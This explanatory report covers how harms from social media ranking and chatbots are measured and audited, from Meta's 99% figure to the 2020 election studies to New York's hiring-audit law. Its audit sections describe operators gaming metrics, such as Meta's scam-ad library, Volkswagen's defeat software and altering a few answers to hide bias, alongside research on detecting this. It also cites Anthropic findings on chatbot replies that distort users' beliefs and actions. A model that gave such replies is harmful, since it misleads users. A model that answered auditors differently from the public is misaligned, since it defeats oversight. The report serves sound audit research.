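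The number of violations is 43 million or 26, depending on what counts as one violation. Dividing 43 million by 26 gives about 1.65 million, and New Mexico has roughly two million people, so the larger number presumably includes each statement once for each person it could have deceived. The choice matters because the award works out at about $580 per violation. Meta's lawyers argued for at most $3.4 billion, and the company could still persuade an appeal court to reduce the number of violations. The 43 million is a legal count of deceptive statements under one state's law, not a measure of how many people had their data misused or were harmed.

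During the case, Meta's lawyers said the company now catches and removes an estimated 99% of the content that breaks its standards. The accuracy of such a figure depends on the estimate of how much violating content the company missed, which has to come from a random sample of everything it left up.

### Estimates from chatbot conversations

Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can't sample what other people see. Operators have started to publish estimates based on software that reads the conversations and counts those that fit a definition of the violation.

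In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method could change the figures significantly.

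The Rogan-Gladen correction shows how large the effect could be. Suppose OpenAI's software flags 0.15% of users and catches 80% of the people it should. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of everybody else, the true figure is 0.125%, or about a million people. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, which is one more person in every two thousand, the true figure falls by half, to about half a million.

These are also counts of people in distress, whereas a violation would be a harmful or negligent reply by the chatbot. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave replies that met the company's standards 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a sound estimate of how many received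 bad replies. To estimate how common bad replies are, somebody would have to judge the replies in a random sample of real conversations of this kind.

Anthropic researchers came closer to measuring the chatbot's own part in January 2026, when they published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, with values that aren't really theirs, or acting against their own values. A language model rated each conversation so that researchers didn't have to read private chats. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000.

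These rates are per conversation, so heavy users face a higher risk. If severe conversations were spread evenly across users, somebody who has 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of at least one in the most common severe category. They are almost certainly concentrated among some users, since most people who ask for help with tasks such as spreadsheets are unlikely to lose touch with reality. The researchers measured the potential for harm visible in the text, and usually couldn't tell what the person did or believed afterwards.

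A survey wouldn't easily fill that gap, because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief doesn't know that the belief is false. Surveys are better suited to violations that people can recognise and report, such as a 14-year-old receiving an unwanted picture. Anthropic's researchers found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, so counting complaints or asking people whether they were satisfied could make these conversations look better than the rest.

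## Establishing whether the algorithm is the cause

Meta's internal survey found that a quarter of Instagram users had witnessed hate within a week, but it couldn't show whether this was because of Instagram's ranking or the accounts those users had chosen to follow. Auditors of job advertisements dealt with a similar problem by running matched advertisements side by side. A social feed is harder to test because each user's past behaviour partly determines its contents.

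### Why exposure doesn't show cause

A record of what someone watched can't show on its own whether the algorithm was the cause. If a man watches far-right videos on YouTube every evening, he may have gone looking for them, or YouTube may have kept recommending them after he watched one out of curiosity. People who make political videos may also have noticed that angry ones get more views, and made more of them. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how these influences reinforce one another. Algorithms adapt to what people do, and people who want attention copy whatever the algorithms reward.

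*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains why two common kinds of study can't separate the recommender's effect from users' own preferences. Panel studies record what real people watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Audits with test accounts that always click on a recommendation include no real person's choices for comparison. Such an account may well end up watching far-right videos, but if a real user would have watched even more of them by following their own tastes, the recommendations would reduce that user's exposure.

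### Amplification depends on the alternative

*Amplification* is the extra exposure that a ranking algorithm gives to content compared with a stated alternative ranking. One way to measure it uses *reach*, the number of people who saw at least one item from a given set. For two groups of equal size,

amplification = (reach under the current ranking ÷ reach under the alternative) − 1

Suppose a platform's ranking shows hostile political posts to 3,000 of 10,000 users in a day. How much it amplifies them depends on how many of those users would have seen one under a different ranking:

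| Alternative ranking | Users reached | Amplification by the current ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 2,000 | +50% |
| Posts that users say they want | 1,500 | +100% |
| Most-shared posts first | 4,000 | −25% |

A critic could say that the platform doubles the reach of hostile posts, the platform could say that it cuts their reach by a quarter, and both could be right if they are comparing the algorithm with different alternatives. Many people who use the term "amplification" admit that it is imprecise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic displacement of social trust*. Stating which alternative the algorithm is being compared with removes much of the imprecision.

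Most studies compare the algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. This baseline is convenient because some platforms offer it as an option, but it favours accounts that post often. On X, posts from news organisations make up about 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. This difference could mean that the algorithm demotes news, or that the chronological feed favours news organisations because they post often.

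### Test accounts that copy a real person

Hosseinmardi's team supplied the missing comparison by building test accounts that each copied a real person's YouTube viewing and then stopped copying it. The team selected 125 YouTube viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 93 came from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right, and 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news.

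For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three picked from YouTube's recommendations instead. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random one from the sidebar, and the third took a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video's partisanship by the channel that published it.

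On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that kept copying the person. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right video in the viewing history. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to copying a moderate viewer. After 30 to 40 videos, far-right videos had largely disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

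This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not, on average, pull people towards the far right. The results may not apply to earlier years, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the changes had cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The study covered only desktop viewing and compressed months of activity into two or three days.

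The comparison is also limited because YouTube was recommending videos to the real people too, which influenced their later choices. The study therefore compares relying entirely on recommendations with using YouTube normally, and doesn't show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommendations. The method can measure which videos people are exposed to, but it can't measure whether those videos persuade them, because a test account has no opinions.

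### Comparing two timelines

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the chronological timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), written partly by Twitter staff, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. It measured the reach of tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, counting a tweet as seen if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second.

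Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties compared. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country.

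But when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap, and a party's reach counts each person only once. Suppose each party has two politicians, who reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline and 150 people each on the ranked one, so every politician's amplification is 50%. If the two politicians in one party still reach the same 150 people, the party's amplification is also 50%. If the two in the other party have only 100 people in common, they reach 200 between them, and that party's amplification is 100%.

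Random assignment makes this strong evidence about what people saw, but the ranking algorithm also affected the control group. People on the chronological timeline saw tweets that their friends had found through the ranked timeline and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make their amplification figures too low. Twitter was also using the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm changed during the experiment.

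Milli and colleagues, who found more hostility in the ranked timeline than in the other, also built a third by sorting each user's roughly twenty tweets according to whether the user wanted to see more like them. This timeline contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what users say they want might therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it any fairer to their opponents.

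The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline in this study, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in that timeline. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

Even if a ranking makes a feed more hostile, the hostility may not change anyone's attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested for such a change without X's cooperation. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared on screen.

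A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four signs made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension began moving these posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 participants completed the ten-day study.

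Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.5 points colder. The uncertainty is wide, with the warming plausibly anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, which makes a shift of two points in a hundred sound large. The comparison also does not show that the change would last, even for a few weeks. Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no significant difference in emotions.

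The experiment shows that the mix of posts in a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show how much X's own ranking affects those feelings, because the researchers changed the mix themselves. The journalist Simon Makin reports that the tool, like other browser extensions, also misses people who use the app.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a longer experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. During the 2024 election, 2,000 American partisans spent eight weeks on one of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, or one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), engagement ranking amplified toxic political posts,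 and the third feed reduced that amplification without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers built the engagement feed to imitate those on larger platforms, but the real feeds may behave differently.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

The most direct test is to randomly assign real users to the platform's ranking or to an alternative, and then measure what they think. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this without X's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid American users to stay on either the "For you" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, or the chronological "Following" feed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

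About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, switching to the algorithm moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

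Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had almost no effect on the same index (0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. Anyone who later switches to the chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they follow, so switching off the algorithm doesn't undo its earlier influence. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not.

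However, people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may be unusual. They were older and better educated than the rest. The result held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed. The researchers compared everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they had stayed on it, so the result probably understates the effect on those who did.

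### The dispute over the 2020 election studies

The best-known evidence that feed algorithms don't change political attitudes comes from Facebook and Instagram. In July 2023, *Science* published three papers by independent academics and Meta employees. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), describes an experiment that moved a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election.

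The change had large effects on what people did and saw. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The normal algorithm had therefore been reducing one kind of bad content and increasing another. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments, which reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

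*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment, which the paper had not reported. The changes were intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group kept the normal algorithm, so its feed changed partway through the experiment. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

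Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, and the emergency measures could explain part of that gap. If the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed had about 59. If the measures had cut the number in the algorithmic feed by 24%, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them. The algorithm would then still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by roughly 22% instead of 41%.

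This comparison is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment. A surge in election lies could also have hidden some of the measures' effect. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the 63 changes, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Meta reversed several of them in late November or December 2020, before the experiment ended, and reinstated them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The public still doesn't know the dates or effects of most of the other changes.

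The original research team stood by its methods and results. According to Jackson, the team argued that it had warned readers of complications that Meta left out of its own account of the findings. The paper did caution that a different ranking system might produce different results, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, an academic the project had appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), to make sure that readers of the paper would learn of the concerns.

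The random assignment is still valid despite this criticism, so the study still shows what happened when people left Facebook's algorithm during those three months. But the algorithm was unusually cautious for part of that time, which makes the result weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary year. The related experiments ran in the same season on the same company's platforms, so they may share this weakness.

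In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner also says that Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show little effect and pushed to finish those papers early. The order of publication could have influenced the headlines, but it is not evidence that the results are wrong.

The findings of little or no effect deserve considerable weight. Researchers who worked with Meta and researchers who worked without X's help both found that switching off an algorithm for weeks did not measurably change people's politics. Anyone who claims that ranking polarised a country needs more evidence than the fact that angry posts do well in feeds. But the X experiment gives a specific reason why switching an algorithm off could fail to show the effects of switching it on. Guess and colleagues mostly tested the effect of switching off an algorithm that people had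 used for years.

### What short experiments on individuals can't detect

All these experiments compare some users with others on the same platform, so they miss any effect of the algorithm that both groups share. Suppose a ranking algorithm makes users 1 point more hostile through the posts it shows them directly, and everyone 4 points more hostile through arguments with friends, news coverage and the behaviour of politicians. The total effect is 5 points, but an experiment that gives some users a different feed will measure only 1, because those users still have the same friends, news and politicians.

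*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues for this reason that randomised trials are much better for measuring effects on individuals than effects on a whole society, such as polarisation. Assigning entire towns or countries to different rankings would capture more of the shared effect, but not all of it, because people also talk to others elsewhere. Such a trial would also need the operator's cooperation and have far fewer units to compare.

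Changes in what people post are particularly hard to detect. If a ranking rewards outrage, a newspaper may write angrier headlines, which readers moved to a chronological feed would still see. Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiment could not measure this effect, and neither could their own comparison. An auditor could look for such changes by collecting posts from the same creators before and after a ranking change, along with posts by similar creators on a platform that made no change. But operators rarely announce ranking changes in enough detail for this.

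Another gap is that short experiments can miss slow effects. Seven weeks may be long enough to change someone's view of a news story but not their party, which people often keep for decades. Over years, the effects of repeated exposure could add up, or they could fade as people get used to it. A short experiment can't show which happens, so we can't estimate the effect over a decade by multiplying a weekly effect by the number of weeks. These gaps mean that the experiments can't rule out a large effect on society, but the gaps aren't evidence of one.

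### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

Courts ask a different causal question, such as whether a platform harmed a particular person. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million in damages. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

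The jury had to decide what had happened to one person, whereas an experiment estimates an average over many. Suppose a platform lowers the well-being of one teenager in 500 by 30 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect the others. The average falls by only 0.06 points, and an experiment with 5,000 teenagers would include about ten of those harmed, too few to change the average noticeably. So the young woman's claim could be true even if experiments find no average effect. A verdict in her favour, though, can't show whether the platforms harm one teenager in 500 or one in five.

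The case also concerned the platforms' design, and ranking is only one part of it. An experiment that changes the order of posts but keeps the notifications and endless scrolling wouldn't test the whole design.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta then appealed the verdict in July 2026, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Both appeals were pending at the last report.

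## Keeping measurements valid when the operator has reason to game them

The methods described so far work best when the operator doesn't react to being measured. Once a regulator publishes a metric and attaches penalties to it, the operator has a reason to improve its score, and there may be easier ways to do that than reducing the harm. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem will matter more as regulators rely on metrics. Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has proposed collecting safety metrics when platforms test their recommendation systems.

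In 2024, Japanese officials judged how well Meta handled scams by searching its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff noticed this "simple test" and focused on removing the scam ads that such searches would find, according to internal documents in a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and a prominent legislator praised the improvement. Japan did not then require Meta to verify all its advertisers. Meta had estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

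Meta denies misleading anyone. Its spokesman said the company removes these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. The removals did protect some users. But suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the officials find 500 of them by searching the library. If Meta removes those 500, the officials will find none when they repeat the same searches, although 95% of the scams are still running. Checking a fresh random sample of ads each time would be a better test.

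An operator can also treat an auditor differently from the public. Volkswagen did this when it sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators uncovered the software only after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

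### Checking answers against an independent record

An auditor who sees only the answers that an operator gives to auditors can't tell whether the public gets the same ones. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that asking more questions doesn't solve this. The auditor needs a second source that the operator doesn't control, such as records donated by users, to compare with the operator's answers for a random sample of cases.

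If an operator has altered *m* of *n* answers and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, then

P(finding at least one altered answer) = 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

Suppose the operator has altered 20 of 1,000 answers. Each check has a 98% chance of landing on an unaltered one, so 100 checks will find at least one alteration with a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. (The formula allows the auditor to pick the same answer twice. With 100 different answers, the probability is 88%.)

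An operator can sometimes change an audit's result by altering very few answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that two altered answers can hide a gap of one percentage point in an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups. Checking 40 of the 400 would catch at least one altered answer only 19% of the time.

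The record may also contain errors. Suppose the answers are yes or no and the record is wrong in 5% of cases. An honest operator would then produce about five mismatches in 100 checks, so a single mismatch would not prove tampering. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the auditor would have to require at least ten mismatches, and the chance of catching the operator who altered 20 answers would drop from 87% to about 14%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,000 checks, as many as there are answers.

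The more answers an operator alters, the more easily an auditor can detect the manipulation with an imperfect record. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a heavily biased system using US census data, and had the operator alter just enough answers to pass the audit. The auditor guessed people's sex from their first names, with 94.2% accuracy. When it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, it caught the operator 70% of the time. With about 340, it caught the operator every time but had fewer queries left to measure the bias. The auditor also has to estimate the record's error rate from an outside source, such as a census, because an operator that supplied the figure could set it high enough to explain away the mismatches.

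A chatbot can perform differently for auditors than for the public even when its operator isn't gaming the audit. Researchers often test chatbots through the interface for software developers, while most people use the website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the developer interface and the website. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The gap is not evidence of manipulation, because the companies add hidden instructions on their websites and don't usually disclose exactly which model version answers. But an auditor who used only the developer interface would have overestimated how accurate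 these chatbots are for the public.

An independent record can also show what an operator's data leave out. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended to two test accounts around elections in Germany and the United States, then looked for them in the research tools the platforms provide under the DSA. Up to about half of the posts and up to 83% of the accompanying data were missing. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of information, but Meta's research tool offered 100. The researchers attribute the losses to the platforms' restrictions on what they share, which is different from falsifying answers. Both platforms have since revised their rules on what to include.

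### Using prior knowledge of plausible answers

An auditor who has no record of the answers ordinary users receive may still know the correct answers in some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such cases, asking the operator about them, and counting the mistakes. For a system that detects smiles, the cases could be photographs that people have labelled. An operator that changes its answers to make two groups look equal will usually get more of them wrong, so an unusually high number of mistakes is a warning sign.

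The auditor has to keep the labelled cases secret, because an operator that knew them could make its answers look both fair and accurate. The labels also have to be close to the truth, or the auditor will accuse honest operators. Finally, the correct answers have to differ somewhat between the groups. If they are already equal, the operator can make its answers more equal without making them less plausible, and the method can't detect the change.

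Easy tasks also leave the operator less room to alter answers, because the auditor doesn't have to tolerate as many mistakes. Suppose the auditor tolerates 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers because the best known systems make that many. An operator whose system makes only 80 could alter up to 20 correct answers without exceeding the limit.

In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census data, the simulated operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of test cases to as many as 5,000 nearly eliminated the hidden gap when the task was detecting smiles, but not when the task was harder, such as predicting who has a job. The method is therefore probably weakest for decisions such as lending, where nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

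### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

The checks described above are harder to defeat if the operator can't tell which queries matter. Some methods assume it can't. For example, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for hospitals, employers and other organisations to pool their results without sharing their queries. Because some members might secretly work for the operator, the method gives less weight to anyone whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In tests, a clearly unfair model never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. But the method assumes that the operator answers the auditors as it would anyone else.

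Godinot and colleagues use cryptography to hide the auditor's choice, in what they call an *oblivious audit*:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of cases.
2. The operator records its answer to every case and commits to the answers with a digital fingerprint, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random sample of the cases. A technique called *private information retrieval* prevents the operator from learning which answers these are, and the auditor from seeing any others.
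4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups, and compares some answers with ones it already has from an independent source.

An operator that wants to be confident of passing has to alter answers throughout the large set, which gives the auditor more chances to find an alteration. The researchers calculated this effect for an operator that wanted to hide half of its gap between groups and an auditor with 50 independent answers. In each scenario, the large set contained twice as many cases as the auditor's sample.

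| Data and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of alterations roughly quadruples, but they are spread over twice as many answers, so each check is only about twice as likely to find one. Detection remains very unlikely with the Twitter posts because a few alterations are enough to hide half the gap. The gap is tiny, and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the set.

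Even this improvement depends on how much risk the operator will accept. In these examples, the operator erases the whole gap in the large set, because the auditor's sample could by chance show a larger gap than the full set does. An operator that erased only half the gap would be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit, but it would fail the audit about half the time.

Retrieving an answer requires modest computation, taking about 28 milliseconds from a 128-megabyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The operator also has to answer many more questions than the auditor will use, and a regulator probably needs legal power to make the operator take part. The operator and auditor have to agree on a large set of cases that resembles real use and includes enough people from small groups. Because the operator knows this set, it could still treat all of those cases differently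 from the public's, so the auditor also needs some independent answers. Running the system on encrypted questions would avoid the need for a shared set, but it is usually much slower.

### Giving every version the highest score

These checks concern false answers, but a metric can also be misleading when every answer is genuine, if it scores versions of the same content differently. Suppose a regulator uses software to score posts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and requires a feed's average score to stay below a limit. If the software gives one wording of an insult 0.95 and another 0.15, the average can fall while people see just as many insults.

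Burnat and Davidson propose grouping different versions of a sentence and giving each version the highest score in its group. For example, one group might contain four sentences that express hatred of women using different verbs. If the highest score among them were 0.95, all four would receive 0.95, so replacing one with another would not change the average.

The new metric also limits how much harmful content a feed can contain. Let

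- *H* be the share of recommendations that are harmful;
- *M* be the average score, using the highest score in each group;
- the *budget* be the largest value of *M* that the regulator allows;
- the *coverage* be the lowest score that any harmful group receives under this metric.

Every harmful recommendation scores at least as much as the coverage, and no recommendation scores below zero. So *M* is at least coverage × *H*, which gives

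*H* ≤ *M*/coverage ≤ budget/coverage

With a budget of 0.20 and coverage of 0.85, at most 0.20/0.85, or about 23.5%, of recommendations can be harmful. With coverage of 0.10, the cap is 200%, which is useless because a share can't exceed 100%. Coverage is this low if the software fails to recognise every version in some harmful group. The regulator then needs better software or a separate check for that group.

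A cap of 23.5% would not reassure many parents. The regulator would need a budget of 0.0085 to lower it to 1%. But even the harmless posts in Burnat and Davidson's example score between 0.05 and 0.14, so no feed could meet that budget. The regulator can therefore use the metric to rule out very bad feeds, but not to certify that a feed is nearly free of harm, unless the software scores harmless posts very close to zero.

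The cap also depends on people having grouped and labelled the versions correctly. If they may have made mistakes, the auditor has to add an allowance for error to the cap. With a budget of 0.20, coverage of 0.90 and an allowance of 0.18, the cap rises from about 0.22 to 0.40. The allowance has to cover the highest error rate for any single version, because the average could be low even if the platform very often recommends one mislabelled version. Burnat and Davidson suggest having at least three people judge each version.

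All the tests used synthetic scores. In 500 invented catalogues of content, a simulated platform chose the recommendations that benefited it most within a budget of 0.20. When the metric scored each version separately, everything the platform recommended was harmful. The harmful share fell to an average of 11.6% when the metric used the highest score in each group of versions, and to 26.6% when it used the group's average score. These results illustrate the mathematics, but they don't show how well the metric would work on a real platform, where people would have to decide which posts mean the same thing.

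### What the defences don't cover

All these defences assume that the auditor is independent and has chosen a sensible metric. A badly chosen metric is a poor measure of harm even when the operator reports it honestly, and none of the defences prevents an operator from lobbying for a weaker definition or a higher budget before the audit starts.

Harm can also move to places the metric doesn't cover. After Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, scam ads there declined, but Meta's internal documents show that its system redirected blocked ads to users in other countries, according to Carrier Management. A metric limited to Taiwan would have shown the decline but missed the ads redirected elsewhere.

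Finally, the operator can change its system after the audit ends, leaving the auditor with a result for a system that the public no longer uses. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2025 paper and call for continuous or adaptive audits. The digital fingerprint in an oblivious audit doesn't help, because it commits the operator only to the answers it has already given.

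## Keeping watch: required audits, regulators and user reports

The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy agreement, acting on violations that newspapers had uncovered. The new settlement required committees and procedures, but almost no technical means of checking whether Facebook complied. Kearns and Roth write in their Brookings article that American technology regulators typically learn of damage after it happens, impose a fine and can't tell whether anything has changed.

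### Supervising algorithms like financial markets

Kearns and Roth propose that regulators run programs that continuously send carefully designed queries to companies' systems. For example, when some customers alleged that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men, a regulator with access to the model could have tested the claim confidentially, perhaps by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex.

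Finance offers a precedent for giving regulators access to confidential data. The Securities and Exchange Commission and two other American supervisory bodies see the price, volume and parties of individual trades. These data could reveal a hedge fund's secret strategy, but the rules allow the agencies to use them only for supervision, such as detecting insider trading.

The first of three objections that Kearns and Roth consider is that access would expose trade secrets and help people game the systems. They reply that only regulators would get access, under restrictions like those in finance. This deals with secrecy well, but financial regulators receive records of real trades, whereas a regulator that queries a model sees only how it answers the regulator. An operator that recognises the queries can answer them differently, just as Volkswagen's cars ran differently during emissions tests.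 The financial precedent therefore better supports giving regulators regular samples of real decisions, with queries as a supplement.

Another objection is that several companies may cause a harm together, as when rival advertisers' bids helped keep women from seeing a careers ad. Kearns and Roth reply that measuring the bias is still the first step towards a solution. They are right about detection, but a regulator also has to decide which companies must change and how. Continuously measuring the bias won't show that without experiments that separate the causes.

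Finally, agencies employ few people trained in computer science or statistics. Kearns and Roth accept that the agencies' staff would have to change considerably, but say there is no viable alternative. The lack of an alternative is a reason to try, but it isn't evidence that an agency can do the work. New York City and the European Union have since tried versions of this oversight, with very different results.

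### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the summary must give each group's impact ratio, but that the law sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

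For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers with no audit report they could find did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that has decided not to disclose it.

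Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare results to see whether a tool was getting better or worse.

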